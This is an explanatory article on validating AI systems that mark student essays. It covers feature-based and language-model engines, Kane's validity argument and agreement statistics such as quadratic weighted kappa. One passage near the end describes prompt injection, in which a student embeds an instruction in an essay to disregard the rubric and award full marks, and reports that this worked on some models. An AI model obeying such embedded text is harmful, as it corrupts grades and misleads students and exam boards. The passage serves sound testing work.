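# How to validate AI systems that grade students

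## What grades are for and how machines produce them

Automated marking is the use of software to assign marks to students' written work. Researchers have worked on it since the 1960s, for most of that time treating it as two separate problems: short answers of up to two or three sentences, marked on whether the content is right, and essays, usually of about 300 words, marked on how well the student writes. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can attempt both. The reasons for wanting such software have changed little. Marking is slow and expensive, and two people who mark the same essay often disagree. In *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper published in January 2026 by England's qualifications regulator, Ofqual, Williamson finds that efficiency is the most common motive and also mentions consistency and perceived fairness.

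Software that grades student work is usually called a scoring engine, or engine for short. A marker is a person who does the same job. Whether an engine's marks are good enough depends on how they will be used.

### One essay, several purposes

Suppose a fifteen-year-old writes 400 words arguing that her town should close its main street to cars, and an experienced marker gives the essay 14 out of 20. For certification, the 14 may be all that anyone needs, because it places her writing, on that day, at the standard the course requires. As feedback, it is nearly useless, because she cannot tell from it that her second paragraph answers an objection nobody would raise, or that she never supports her claim about shop takings. A college choosing between her and a boy with 15 wants to predict how each will do in two years, but two markers often differ by more than one mark on the same essay. If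 officials average her year group's marks to hold the school to account, they need the marks to reflect teaching, but the marks also reflect what the students knew before they arrived and who helped them at home.

Newton (2007), in *Evaluating assessment systems*, a paper for a parliamentary inquiry into testing in England, counts 22 uses of assessment results, from choosing a school to adjusting the national accounts. He separates the conclusion designers build a test to support (the "design-inference", typically about attainment at the time of testing) from the conclusion somebody later draws from the result (the "use-inference"). His example is a science test that children in England took at the end of primary school. A head of science who uses the results to sort new pupils into sets is drawing a conclusion about attainment after a summer away. A tutor who uses them to steer a pupil towards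 three separate sciences is drawing one about general aptitude, and a parent who uses them to compare primary schools is drawing one about the quality of teaching. Even if the test measured attainment perfectly on the day, Newton argues, conclusions would become less accurate the further they moved from attainment on that day, so each use needs its own check.

No More Marking, an assessment company, argues in *Designing the perfect assessment system, part 1* that an assessment that has to fit many purposes generally ends up fulfilling none. That is probably too strong, since a carefully awarded exam mark can both certify a student and help a college to select. But different purposes do have different requirements. In *Improving Assessment Systems by Clarifying Testing Purposes*, Ho argues that selection should be clearly linked to the selecting organisation's mission, and that accountability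 should rest on several measures with achievable targets.

Mistakes also vary in how much harm they do. In everyday classroom work, Newton points out, teacher and student keep talking and can catch an error quickly, whereas a wrong examination result can damage a student's chances repeatedly. Specialists call an assessment high-stakes when its results have such serious consequences. The same engine could therefore be accurate enough to comment on a draft but indefensible for a final grade. *New AI tool helps teachers mark geography essays* (Tushara, 2026) describes a teacher in Singapore who already separates these uses. Ghazali Abdul Wahab, who teaches English, uses a tool called Markly to comment on his students' drafts but leaves its grading function off, and grades the finished work himself without AI.

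### Construct, rubric, reliability, validity

The *construct* is the knowledge or skill that an assessment's designers want to measure. For the essay on the main street, it is the ability to argue in writing. Nobody can observe that ability directly, so a marker has to infer it from a piece of writing, using a *rubric*. The *Assessment Glossary* of the US National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) describes a rubric as the established criteria for scoring, including rules, principles and illustrations. British examiners usually call it a "mark scheme". With an analytic rubric, the marker scores qualities such as ideas and organisation separately and then combines the scores; with a holistic rubric, the marker makes a single overall judgement.

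*Reliability* is how far the same work would get the same mark again, from another marker or on another occasion. Classical test theory treats an observed mark X as the sum of a "true score" T, the average that a student would earn over an unlimited number of equivalent tests, and a random error E. Reliability is then the share of the variance in marks that comes from true scores:

reliability = Var(T) / Var(X)

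If the marks in a year group have a variance of 16, and random error accounts for 4 of it, reliability is 12/16, or 0.75. The name "true score" is misleading because it means the average of whatever the test measures, which may be the wrong thing. An engine that awarded one mark for every thirty words would give a 400-word essay 13 every time, but it would be measuring length.

*Validity* is how far evidence and theory support a given interpretation and use of the marks. This definition follows the 2014 *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. In slides on the *Standards*, the US National Institute of Statistical Sciences (NISS, 2015) stresses that each use requires its own evidence, so calling an engine "validated" without naming the use is imprecise. Marks can fall short because they leave out part of the construct (*construct underrepresentation*), as when an engine gives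 credit for grammar and vocabulary but not for whether the reasons support the conclusion. They can also vary with something unrelated to the construct, such as typing speed (*construct-irrelevant variance*).

### Page's trins and proxes

As a high school English teacher in the early 1950s, Ellis Page took a box of essays home to mark at weekends, while the mathematics teachers did not (Viadero, 1995, *Making the Grade*). In December 1964, at the University of Connecticut, he began Project Essay Grade (PEG), and histories of the field usually begin with it.

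In *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* (1967), Page coined the words *trin* and *prox* to distinguish what the project could not measure directly from what it could. A *trin* is an intrinsic quality that matters to a human judge, such as aptness of word choice. A *prox*, now called a *proxy*, is something a computer can measure that approximates a trin or correlates with it, such as the proportion of words not on a list of common ones.

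PEG was a *feature-based engine*, and the basic procedure is still in use. At least four teachers independently judged each of 272 essays by students in grades 8 to 12. Page's team guessed which measurable features might go along with those judgements and settled on 30, among them the length of the essay, the average length of its words, and counts of commas, prepositions and spelling errors. Clerks typed the essays onto punched cards, and a program counted the features. Multiple regression, a standard statistical method, then found the weights that best predicted the teachers' judgements from the counts:

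predicted mark = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₃₀x₃₀

Each x is a measurement from the essay and each b is a weight. Marking a new essay takes only counting, multiplying and adding.

A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match with the teachers' grades, and 0 would mean no relation. Average word length correlated with the grades at 0.51, the number of commas at 0.34 and essay length at 0.32. The use of common words (−0.48) and apostrophes (−0.23) was associated with lower grades. All thirty features together had a correlation of 0.71. When Page took weights from 138 essays and applied them to 138 others, the engine's grades correlated with the teachers' grades about as closely as the teachers' grades did with one another.

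Anyone with statistical training can inspect an engine of this kind and read the weight it gives each feature, including commas. But features are chosen because they predict marks, and the procedure doesn't check whether they measure anything a student has learned. Page acknowledged that his programs largely ignored word order. Shuffling the words within each sentence of an essay would not have changed its length, its word lengths or its number of prepositions.

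In a later trial, Page recruited 32 English teachers to rate 256 essays on five traits, and his team fitted the same 30 features to each trait. The features predicted the ratings for ideas (0.72) and creativity (0.71) slightly better than those for mechanics (0.69), which covers matters such as spelling and punctuation. Page took this as an answer to critics who had expected a computer to fail at judging creativity. It is at least as good a reason for suspicion, because counting dashes and commas doesn't measure ideas. The counts presumably predicted well because the students weren't writing with the formula in mind, and those with ideas also tended to use longer and more varied words.

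The central problem of automated marking is that a proxy can predict marks without measuring learning. The prediction holds as long as the proxy and the skill occur together, but a student can produce the proxy without the skill. When Page revived PEG in the 1990s, its scores correlated at about 0.88 with the average of six judges on 300 essays that had not been used to fit it. Yet Viadero also spoke to a student who had got a high score for a grammatical essay on the danger that rabid aardvarks and swimming-pool tsunamis posed to a children's recreation club.

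Page's side argued that few students would risk failing a real examination with a nonsense essay, and that the software could flag odd ones. Page himself recommended that one or more human judges look at every essay, at least for now. Page and his colleagues answered the worry that teachers would coach students to write long rather than well by saying they did not plan to disclose which features the engine measured. Secrecy may protect the correlation for a while, but it gives up the main advantage of a feature-based engine, which is that teachers and students can check what a mark is based on.

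How much it matters that an engine relies on proxies depends on what the grades are for. Such an engine might estimate the average standard of ten thousand essays quite well. But it would be useless for advising students, because its advice would be to use longer words and fewer apostrophes.

### Engines without a list of features

A *neural network trained on human marks* learns, like PEG, from answers that markers have already scored, but nobody chooses the features. Software turns the text into numbers and passes them through many layers of simple calculations with adjustable weights. At first the marks are arbitrary. A training algorithm compares each one with the human mark, adjusts the weights to shrink the gap, and repeats this across the whole set of answers. The trained network may contain millions of weights, and no single weight stands for a nameable feature such as commas. Even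 the network's designers cannot follow how it combines them, so whether its marks rest on the construct is, as Williamson puts it, unknown until somebody investigates. Investigators can use methods such as saliency analysis, which estimates how much each part of an answer influenced the mark, but these methods can produce misleading explanations.

A *fine-tuned language model* is trained in two stages. A technology company first trains a very large network, such as Google's BERT, to predict words in an enormous body of general text. An exam board or vendor then trains the network further on human-marked answers until it can sort new answers into score points. This second stage refines the representation of language learned in the first. The board or vendor controls the marked answers but not the general text, and usually cannot fully describe what that text contained. Experts can inspect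 the model's workings no better than those of the smaller network.

A *prompted language model* is not trained on local marks. A teacher or exam board gives a general-purpose model the rubric, the student's answer, perhaps a few marked examples, and an instruction to produce a mark. The model generates its reply, including the mark, piece by piece, with each piece a likely continuation of the text so far. The rubric is only part of the input and does not change the model itself. The reply can include reasons for the mark, but even a fluent explanation is weak evidence of how the model produced it. Williamson cites research showing that the steps a model reports need not be the steps that produced its answer.

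Prompting is appealing when there are few marked answers to train a system on. Exam boards in England rarely have them because they write new questions for each session and seldom reuse them. In essay scoring, however, research up to 2025 found that engines trained for one task still tended to outperform general-purpose ones.

Williamson compares the four kinds of engine as follows.

| Engine | Learns from | Can an expert inspect the basis of a mark? | Same answer, same mark every time? | Where training can introduce bias |
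|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-based engine | Human-marked answers, through features that designers choose | Yes | Yes | Human marks |
| Neural network trained on human marks | Human-marked answers | No | Yes | Human marks |
| Fine-tuned language model | General text, then human-marked answers | No | Not necessarily | Human marks and general text |
| Prompted language model | General text only | No | Not necessarily | General text |

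The column on consistency may surprise readers who expect a computer to give the same work the same grade every time. Researchers have seen large language models give different outputs for identical input, even at the settings meant to prevent this, and a provider can update a model without announcing the change. Some systems are hybrids, such as neural networks that take thousands of named features as input.

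Page could list his proxes and their weights in a table, but nobody can do this for a neural network or a language model. These models may rely on better proxies than PEG did, or on something close to the construct itself, but researchers have to test this by experiment.

### Where engines mark student work in 2026

Automated scoring is best established in large standardised tests. Engines score essays in the Graduate Record Examination, which many American graduate schools use for admissions, and in TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language. Texas also uses an engine to score written answers in its state tests. Programmes like these set similar tasks to similar candidates every year, which makes it worthwhile to gather evidence on how the engine performs.

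Classroom use is newer. Singapore's Education Ministry developed Markly, which geography teachers in secondary schools and junior colleges can now use. Some secondary schools are also piloting it in English, history and social studies. Ghazali, the English teacher who keeps the grades switched off, first marked three to five scripts in detail so that the tool could pick up his style. His students reached their sixth draft two weeks after finishing their first. He told Tushara that marking six rounds by hand would take practically a whole term. The ministry says that teachers review, edit or reject the tool's suggestions before students receive any feedback.

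Universities are still arguing about AI marking. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) reports that they are looking for ways to relieve the pressure on markers, while researchers have found that language models tend to give essays higher marks than humans do. If models raised every mark by the same amount, students' rank order would stay the same, so selection would suffer little harm, but some students who should have failed would pass. Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026) notes that students tend to vehemently oppose academics' use of AI in marking.

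In England's regulated school qualifications, an engine may not be the sole means of deciding a student's mark, although Ofqual encourages work on engines that check human marking. Using an engine is also harder in practice because most candidates there still write by hand, so software would have to transcribe each script first. Williamson warns that a language model used for transcription can "correct" apparent mistakes that the examiner may have needed to see.

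## The validity argument, from a student's answer to a decision

When an exam board marks essays with a scoring engine, people take each mark as a sign of what the student can do and then act on it. Either step can go wrong even when the marking is good, so the board has to defend both steps as well as the engine. Specialists in educational measurement set out the steps from the answer to the decision in a *validity argument*, with the evidence for and against each one.

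### From several kinds of validity to one

Before the 1970s, testers worked with separate kinds of validity. They checked the content of achievement tests, and they checked whether scores on employment tests correlated with performance at work. Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, traces the change that followed to the American civil rights movement. In 1971 the US Supreme Court ruled against a power company that used intelligence tests to select employees for higher-level jobs. The tests had a discriminatory effect on Black workers, and the company had no evidence that the tests related to the work. Even if they measured intelligence well, they could still be the wrong basis for choosing employees.

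Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American organisation behind the GRE and TOEFL, gave the new view its best-known form. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, he calls validity an overall evaluative judgement and distinguishes six aspects of it, which apply to an argumentative essay roughly as follows. The content aspect is whether the task calls for an argument. The substantive aspect is whether students construct an argument as they write, rather than reproduce a memorised one, and the structural aspect is whether the scoring reflects the structure of the skill. Generalisability is whether the marks hold across other tasks and occasions, and the external aspect is how they relate to other measures. The consequential aspect is what happens when people use the marks.

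All six bear on a single judgement, so a tester cannot examine only the most convenient one. It is also hard to know when the work is finished. *Reflections on a framework for validation five years on*, a paper from the exam board Cambridge Assessment, notes that validation on this scale would take monumental effort, especially if it had to include unintended consequences. The paper presents the work of Michael Kane, a measurement theorist, as an attempt to simplify both theory and practice. In Kane's approach, the evidence needed depends on the claims people make about a test.

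### Toulmin's parts and Kane's chain

Kane's approach draws on *The Uses of Argument* (1958), in which the philosopher Stephen Toulmin described how people reason outside formal logic. They move from data to a *claim*. A *warrant* is the general rule that permits the move, *backing* is the evidence for the warrant, and a *rebuttal* is a circumstance in which the warrant fails. For example, a nurse reads 39°C on a thermometer and concludes that the patient has a fever. Her warrant is that thermometers of this type track body temperature, and her backing is the manufacturer's calibration tests. A rebuttal would be that the patient has just drunk hot tea.

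*Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (Kane, 2013) divides validation into two steps. The tester first lists every inference that leads from the answers to the proposed interpretation and use, along with the assumptions behind each inference. Someone then evaluates whether this argument is coherent, complete and plausible. More ambitious claims need more inferences and more evidence.

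Suppose a school-leaving exam includes one argumentative essay, typed in 45 minutes, on whether a town should close its main street to cars. An engine marks it out of 20. The exam board awards a certificate in written argument to everyone with 12 or more, and a local college excuses certificate holders from its first-term writing course. One candidate gets 14. The reasoning that excuses her from the course runs:

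essay → mark of 14 → her average mark on essays like this → her ability to argue in writing → her writing at college → no writing course

The five arrows after the essay are the inferences of scoring, generalisation, explanation, extrapolation and decision. Kane's own chain usually has no separate explanation step. Carol Chapelle, Mary Enright and Joan Jamieson included one in their 2008 validity argument for TOEFL, and it is useful for engines because it links scores to the construct.

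### Five inferences about one essay

*Scoring* is the step from the essay to the 14. The warrant is that the engine gives each essay the mark it deserves under the rubric. The exam board can back this by comparing the engine's marks with those of trained markers and by asking experts to review essays at every mark level. The strongest rebuttal is that the engine based the 14 on a feature that is only correlated with good writing. In 2012 the Hewlett Foundation, an American charity, sponsored a public competition to build scoring engines and ranked the 159 entrants solely on agreement with human marks. Bennett and Zhang, in a chapter of Drasgow's *Technology and Testing* (2016), quote a press report on the entrant who came sixth, a glacier scientist. He had dropped his plan to look for rare words and was counting punctuation instead, because the number of commas predicted the marks so well.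 Page had found much the same in the 1960s. Closer agreement with markers does not rule out this problem, because a good proxy also produces close agreement. The board needs essays in which the proxy is a poor guide to quality, such as a weak argument with many commas.

The college has no interest in the main street as such. It wants to know how the candidate handles arguments in general, and *generalisation* is the inference from this one mark to the average she would get across other topics and other days. The warrant is that one essay is a large enough sample. It usually isn't. Among the research on the GRE that Bennett and Zhang collect is a study of 470 people who each wrote two essays, under somewhat different conditions. Two markers' ratings of the same essay correlated at 0.77 to 0.80, but ratings of two essays by the same person correlated at only 0.55. If marks on any two essays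 correlate at r, and the essays are otherwise equivalent, the reliability of the average of k essays is

reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If a score based on one essay has a reliability of 0.55, a score based on two has 0.71 and a score based on four has 0.83. Marking a single essay better would help only a little, because much of the variation in a student's scores comes from the topic and the day.

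An engine could help by making it affordable to mark more essays. Bennett and Zhang describe a scenario in which American states test 24 million students a year on at least one essay each, with two markers per essay. That comes to nearly 50 million readings, compared with the roughly 26 million ETS handled across all its programmes in 2011. But an engine can also make generalisation look better than it is. Students who like long words tend to use them whatever the topic, so an engine that gives credit for long words will produce very steady marks for each student without measuring argument at all.

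*Explanation* is the inference that candidates with higher average marks get them because they argue better. The obvious alternative is that they write more fluently in general. Our candidate might write clear, correct sentences and get 14 whether or not her reasons supported her conclusion. Correlations offer some evidence. Bennett and Zhang expect marks for writing to correlate with grades in courses that involve a lot of composition, and to correlate less with skills such as keyboarding. An experiment would test the inference more directly. Editors could take real essays and replace the reasons with ones that do not support the conclusion, keeping the length, grammar and vocabulary the same. If the marks barely fell, that would be strong evidence against the warrant.

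College essays are longer than exam essays, and students write them over days or weeks, with sources. *Extrapolation* is the inference that someone who argues well in the exam will also argue well in college essays. For the GRE, researchers surveyed 861 graduate faculty members about the writing tasks that mattered in their courses, and five test developers judged that the scoring criteria fitted almost all of those tasks. This is reasonable backing, but it concerns a similarity between criteria, and it came partly from people who develop tests. The strongest rebuttal is that a 45-minute exam favours quick writers over those who revise well. Answering it requires following candidates into college and looking at their work. A board that has done this with human marks can't assume that the result also holds for an engine's marks. In *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using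 Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*, Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2025) recommend recalculating the correlations with outside measures using the machine's marks, and comparing them with the correlations for human marks.

The *decision* is to excuse her from the writing course. Its warrant is that excusing students who score 12 or more does more good than harm. Kane's own example, which Shepard retells, is an algebra test used to place college students in either calculus or a remedial course. The test has to measure the algebra that calculus requires, and the remedial course has to teach it. A less obvious assumption is that the high scorers would not do better in calculus if they took the remedial course too. Similarly, our candidate may argue well and still have learned a good deal from the writing course, and evidence about the engine can't show whether she would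 have. The engine's accuracy matters more for students near the cut-off. If it is accurate on average but gives one mark too many around 11, it excuses the students the college set up the course for.

Strong evidence for one inference cannot make up for the failure of another, but some uses require fewer inferences. A teacher who lets the engine comment on a draft, for example, makes no prediction about college and needs to show only that the comments are accurate and that they help students write better.

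### Adapting the chain to engines

Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, turned this way of thinking into guidance for engines. They ask for five kinds of evidence: the fit between the engine's capabilities and the purpose of the assessment, agreement with human scores, associations with independent measures, generalisability across tasks and test forms, and the consequences for the population and its subgroups. The last four correspond closely to links in the chain. Fit comes before them, because an engine that cannot distinguish true claims from false ones is a poor choice for a history exam, however well its scores agree with markers' scores on last year's scripts. Their specific guidelines, which include numerical thresholds, are for engines that complement human scoring in high-stakes tests, so an exam board that wants to remove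 the human marker cannot simply adopt them.

Human marks are the usual standard of comparison, and Bennett and Zhang argue that somebody has to validate them first. They call this the "first-order validity argument", a term they take from the measurement researcher Isaac Bejar. It covers much of the same ground as the chain above, but for human marks. It requires checking whether the rubric captures the whole construct, whether markers follow it when they work at speed, whether they mark unusually creative essays correctly, and whether their marks mean the same thing for different groups of students. Close agreement between markers isn't evidence of any of this. Two markers will agree if they both skim for length, or if they both play safe by giving nearly everyone a middling mark, and an engine fitted to their marks will reproduce the habit.

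Bennett and Zhang had to use published research on the GRE to test the scheme, because no American state school test had much relevant research behind it. Even for the GRE, they found far more research on how well markers agree than on how they think. They conclude that human ratings are unlikely to deserve to be the sole criterion, but concede that few testing programmes could gather all the evidence they list.

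For generative AI, Casabianca and colleagues keep most of the older requirements and add several. If an engine is fitted to human marks and those marks are sound, there is some reason to trust the engine's marks. A prompted language model has no such link to human marks, and it lacks the readable weights of a feature-based engine such as ETS's e-rater.

An exam board should justify its choice of model, preferably after trying several. It should keep the exact wording of the prompt and the results of any alternatives, since small changes in the instructions can make large differences to the output. It should also have the model mark the same set of answers repeatedly over time, decide how much variation it will accept, and tell users of the marks about this extra source of error. Casabianca and colleagues ran such a check on two models, both at the setting meant to minimise randomness. A fine-tuned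 version of Meta's Llama was perfectly consistent, but OpenAI's GPT-4 was not. For the school-leaving exam, the worry is that the provider withdraws a model between one summer and the next, so that two year groups hold the same certificate based on marks from different models.

They also want experts to compare the reasons a model gives for its marks with the construct. This is the weakest of the additions, because a model's stated reasons reveal little about how it produced the mark. Testing the model on awkward answers is more informative. One example is a *prompt injection*, in which a student writes an instruction to the model into the essay, such as to disregard the rubric and award full marks. Casabianca and colleagues found that this worked on some models but not others, so a board has to test the model and prompt it will actually use.

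On fairness, they ask for a report on the data behind the model and for checks that go beyond comparing average marks between groups. The board may not be able to produce that report.

Their own trial used an early version of GPT-4, long since superseded, but it still shows that two engines can agree with human markers about equally well and yet produce marks that mean different things. On 246 TOEFL essays, e-rater and GPT-4 scored 0.60 and 0.55 for agreement with human markers on quadratic weighted kappa, a chance-corrected measure on which 1 is perfect agreement. The two engines gave the same mark to only half the essays.

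### Predict, replicate, complement or improve

In the Ofqual working paper, Joanna Williamson distinguishes four claims a developer may make about an engine: that it predicts the results of human marking, replicates human marking along with its flaws, complements human judgement, or improves on it. The claim determines what the evidence has to show and how to interpret a disagreement, such as when a trained marker gives our candidate's essay 11 and the engine gives it 14.

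| Claim | What the evidence has to show | How to read 11 against 14 |
|---|---|---|
| The engine predicts human marks | Human marks are valid, and the engine forecasts them on new essays from similar students | The engine is wrong |
| The engine replicates human marking | The engine's marks are interchangeable with a marker's, with the same strengths and the same mistakes | The engine is wrong, and may be responding to something markers ignore |
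| The engine complements human judgement | Each picks up something relevant that the other misses | The gap may be useful, and somebody should look at the essay |
| The engine improves on human marking | The engine's marks come closer than a marker's to an independent standard | The marker may be wrong |

Prediction is the easiest of these to test, but its validity comes entirely from the human marks and lasts only as long as students keep writing as they did when the developer collected the essays. Replication is a stricter standard, because a predictor can be right on average while making its errors on different essays, or for different students, than a human marker would, whereas a replica should fail where the marker fails. Few exam boards would want to reproduce a marker's errors for their own sake, but doing so would let them use the system and the marker interchangeably without changing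 the meaning of the grade.

To show that an engine complements markers, a developer has to show that the two together do better than either alone. They could plausibly divide the work. ETS notes in a research brief that human raters can judge the quality of an essay's argument and whether its claims are true, but need training, certification and close monitoring to stay consistent. Casabianca and colleagues tested combinations on the TOEFL essays that had two human ratings. The two raters' scores correlated at 0.70. GPT-4's scores correlated with the second rater's at 0.79, and the average of GPT-4's and the first rater's scores had a higher correlation still. Part of the gain will have come from averaging out random error, which adding another human rater would also do, so the result doesn't establish that GPT-4's scores reflected anything in the essays that the first rater had missed.

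Improvement is the hardest claim to support because an engine that matched ordinary markers perfectly would not improve on them. The developer needs a standard other than agreement with those markers, such as the considered marks of a panel of senior examiners or the students' later writing. Improvement is also the most tempting claim to fall back on, because a developer who has not committed to one of the four claims in advance can present agreement as successful replication and disagreement as improvement.

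Williamson adds that the amount of evidence should increase with the stakes and with the engine's influence on the result. An engine that only flags essays for a second human reading needs less evidence than one that decides whether our candidate gets her certificate.

### Whether consequences belong to validity

Suppose the certificate leads schools to drill students in a five-paragraph formula. Everyone in this dispute agrees that the exam board should not ignore this, but they disagree about whether it makes the marks less valid.

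Messick counted consequences among the six aspects of validity. Kane includes them in the last link of the argument, because anyone who proposes a use for a test is claiming that the use will do more good than harm. James Popham, an American testing specialist, objected in 1997 that testers should study social consequences but keep them out of the definition of validity, which he took to be about the accuracy of the conclusions people draw from scores. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden went further in *The Concept of Validity* (2004), defining a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the results. Under this definition, the engine's marks would be valid if the ability to argue in writing exists and differences in it cause differences in the marks, regardless of what colleges and schools then did with them.

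An attraction of this definition is that it makes validity a fact about the world, which an exam board could be right or wrong about regardless of its paperwork. Shepard replies that scores have several causes. If intelligence test scores depend on both intelligence and the chance to practise similar questions, people will rightly dispute the test's validity, and the causal definition offers no way to deal with the mixture. Shepard acknowledges that Borsboom and colleagues do not say the attribute must be the only cause. But if some causal influence is enough, an engine whose marks depend a little on argument and mostly on fluency is a valid measure of argument. An exam board would then not learn what it needs to know from being told that an engine is valid.

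Shepard also replies that testing experts have taught courts, parents and politicians that a "valid" test is fit for its purpose. She thinks it would therefore be a bait-and-switch to certify a test as valid in a narrower sense and leave bias and predictive accuracy to be discussed under another name. She cites a National Research Council panel that in 1982 examined the placement of American children in special education. The panel asked whether the placements helped the children. If they did not, an IQ test was not valid for placing children, however well it measured their current functioning.

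In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, Cizek separates validity, which is how well the evidence supports the intended meaning of the scores, from the separate justification needed for using them in a particular way. He regards the two as incompatible concerns. Shepard answers that the meaning already depends on the use. One of Cizek's examples is whether college admission tests measure preparation for success in college. If high scorers turned out to need remedial writing courses, that would count against both the meaning and the use. Shepard still leaves some considerations, such as the price of a test, outside validity.

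For most purposes, the choice of word matters less than whether someone does the work, and Cizek's scheme would work if someone took responsibility for the second half. But the two halves are hard to separate when an engine does the marking. Once students start producing the engine's proxies on purpose, its marks lose their connection with the ability, and the engine becomes less valid even by the causal definition. A board would miss this if it never looked at how schools responded to the exam.

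In the Center for Assessment's *Exploring Validity Theory in Practice* (2022), Scott Marion describes a public debate with Cizek in which they again disagreed about the role of consequences. Marion and Suzanne Lane later wrote the validity chapter in the latest edition of the field's standard handbook, *Educational Measurement* (NCME, December 2025).

### Whether developers can choose their evidence

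Kane's approach doesn't require every kind of evidence for every test, which saves effort. But someone has to decide which kinds matter, usually the organisation that built the test or wants to sell the engine. It can state the claims it expects to meet, present the data it already has and call the result a validity argument. *Reflections on a framework for validation five years on* says the basic questions are what a tester claims about a test and whether the evidence warrants the claim, but concedes that after a century of theory, much is still unclear about what validation requires in practice.

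Defenders of the approach reply that it makes selective evidence easier to spot. Once the exam board has written out the five inferences behind its certificate, anyone can see that it has twelve studies of scoring and none of extrapolation. Toulmin's scheme also has a place for rebuttals, so a board that lists none has plainly left something out. Kane accepts that developers will look for supporting evidence while they build a test, but expects a more critical appraisal afterwards, preferably by someone else. Shepard says that boards that can afford only one or two studies should use them to test the most important claims, rather than rely on whatever data are easiest to get.

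These replies show how to validate a test honestly, but they don't compel anyone to do it. Shepard's own examples of good practice suggest that it matters who does the validation. Several come from panels of the National Research Council, which did not publish the tests it examined. Another is her research with Elizabeth Graue and others, which found a school readiness test invalid for keeping low-scoring children out of kindergarten. The argument-based approach allows for a negative verdict, but a publisher has little reason to look for one.

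Much of the guidance on engines has come from inside the industry. Bennett and Casabianca's team were at ETS, which owns e-rater, when they wrote, and the Casabianca trial found that e-rater agreed with human markers more closely than GPT-4 did. Even so, Bennett and Zhang criticise vendors for keeping their methods secret and for offering agreement with human raters as the main, and sometimes the only, evidence of validity. Agreement is the easiest evidence to collect, because a developer who has trained an engine on human marks already has the marks.

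## Agreement with human markers and its limits

Most published evidence about scoring engines comes from measuring how closely an engine's marks match those people have already given to the same scripts. In the validity argument, this supports only the first inference, from the essay to its mark. How strongly it does so depends on the statistic, because some popular ones can look excellent even when the engine's marks don't distinguish good essays from bad ones.

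### An engine that always gives the same mark

*Exact agreement* is the percentage of scripts on which the engine and the marker give the same mark. *Adjacent agreement* usually means the percentage on which they differ by no more than one point, though some publishers count only differences of exactly one point.

Suppose that on a three-point scale, 10 of 100 essays deserve a 1, 80 deserve a 2 and 10 deserve a 3. An engine that gives every essay a 2 has 80% exact agreement and 100% adjacent agreement (within one point), even though its marks contain no information about any student.

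*Quadratic weighted kappa* (QWK) exposes the problem by comparing the actual gaps between the two sets of marks with the gaps that chance would produce:

QWK = 1 − Σ(i − j)²Oᵢⱼ / Σ(i − j)²Eᵢⱼ

Here Oᵢⱼ is the number of essays to which the marker gave i and the engine gave j. Eᵢⱼ is the number we would expect if the engine's marks were shuffled at random among the essays. Because the formula squares the gap between the two marks, a two-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap. The result is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

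The engine that always gives a 2 is off by one point on twenty essays, so the top of the fraction is 20. Shuffling a hundred identical marks changes nothing, so the bottom is also 20 and QWK is zero. A second engine correctly marks all ten weak essays and all ten strong ones, but wrongly gives a 1 to ten middling essays and a 3 to another ten. It also has 80% exact and 100% adjacent agreement. But shuffling its marks would raise the total of the squared gaps from 20 to 60 on average, so its QWK is 1 − 20/60, or 0.67.

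The *standardised mean difference* (SMD) checks whether an engine is too generous or too harsh overall:

SMD = (engine's mean mark − markers' mean mark) / standard deviation of the markers' marks

The standardized mean difference (SMD) is worth reporting because an engine that scored every essay two marks higher than the markers did would still correlate perfectly with them. But an engine that gives every essay a 2 also passes this check when the markers' mean is 2, because its SMD is zero.

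### Reading "98.3% within one point"

In November 2026 CoGrader, which sells an AI essay grader to teachers, announced results for its version for STAAR, the Texas state tests. According to EdTech Chronicle's *CoGrader’s Texas STAAR AI Grader Scores Essays Within One Point* (2026), the grader came within one point of the official mark on 98.3% of 1,764 answers and matched it exactly on 80.4%.

CoGrader reports 99.7% agreement within one point for short answers and 96.0% for essays, which its *AI STAAR SCR Grader* describes as scored from 0 to 5. The short-answer figure is much less impressive given the scales used. Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, a technical report on the state's own engine, describes short answers in reading and language arts as worth either one point or two. On a one-point question, any two marks are within one point of each other.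 On a two-point question, an engine could miss only by giving 0 to an answer that deserved 2, or the reverse, so an engine that always gave 1 would never miss. For the two figures to average 98.3%, about three-fifths of the answers must have been short.

Human markers can score almost every answer within one point of each other and still often give different marks. In statistics for MTEL, the Massachusetts licensing tests for teachers, two scorers were within one point on 98.7% of answers to one question but gave the same mark on only 67.4%. The rate of exact agreement can also mislead, because it can be higher on a question where the scoring is less reliable. On one MTEL question, the scorers gave the same mark on 73.1% of answers, with an inter-rater reliability of 0.85. On another, they gave the same mark on 75.2%, but the reliability was only 0.75.

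CoGrader's 80.4% is the more informative figure, and the company compares it with the 63% to 75% agreement it found between pairs of trained Texas raters. But the test answers came from the state's released scoring guides and rater-training materials. Such materials are normally built around exemplars, and ETS's *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* explains that several experts have to agree on an exemplar's mark. An engine should match a mark that experts have agreed on more easily than one rater would match another on an ordinary script. The grader also uses the released scoring guides for calibration, and the company doesn't say in its announcement whether it excluded the test answers from that calibration. It also doesn't give a QWK, an SMD or the spread of marks, any of which would help to rule out an engine that reaches high agreement by giving mostly middle marks.

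None of this shows the grader is bad. CoGrader sells it for practice writing, with a teacher reviewing each score, and a school could reasonably try it on its own scripts for that use. The state evaluates its own engine on exact agreement, quadratic weighted kappa and standardized mean difference, and compares the results with agreement between human raters.

### The usual thresholds

Most testing organisations judge their engines by three rules from Williamson and colleagues, whose framework for high-stakes tests treats agreement as one of five kinds of evidence:

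- The QWK or correlation between engine and human marks should be at least 0.70.
- The QWK between engine and human should be less than 0.10 below the QWK between two humans. Specialists call this drop "degradation".
- The SMD should be smaller than 0.15 in either direction.

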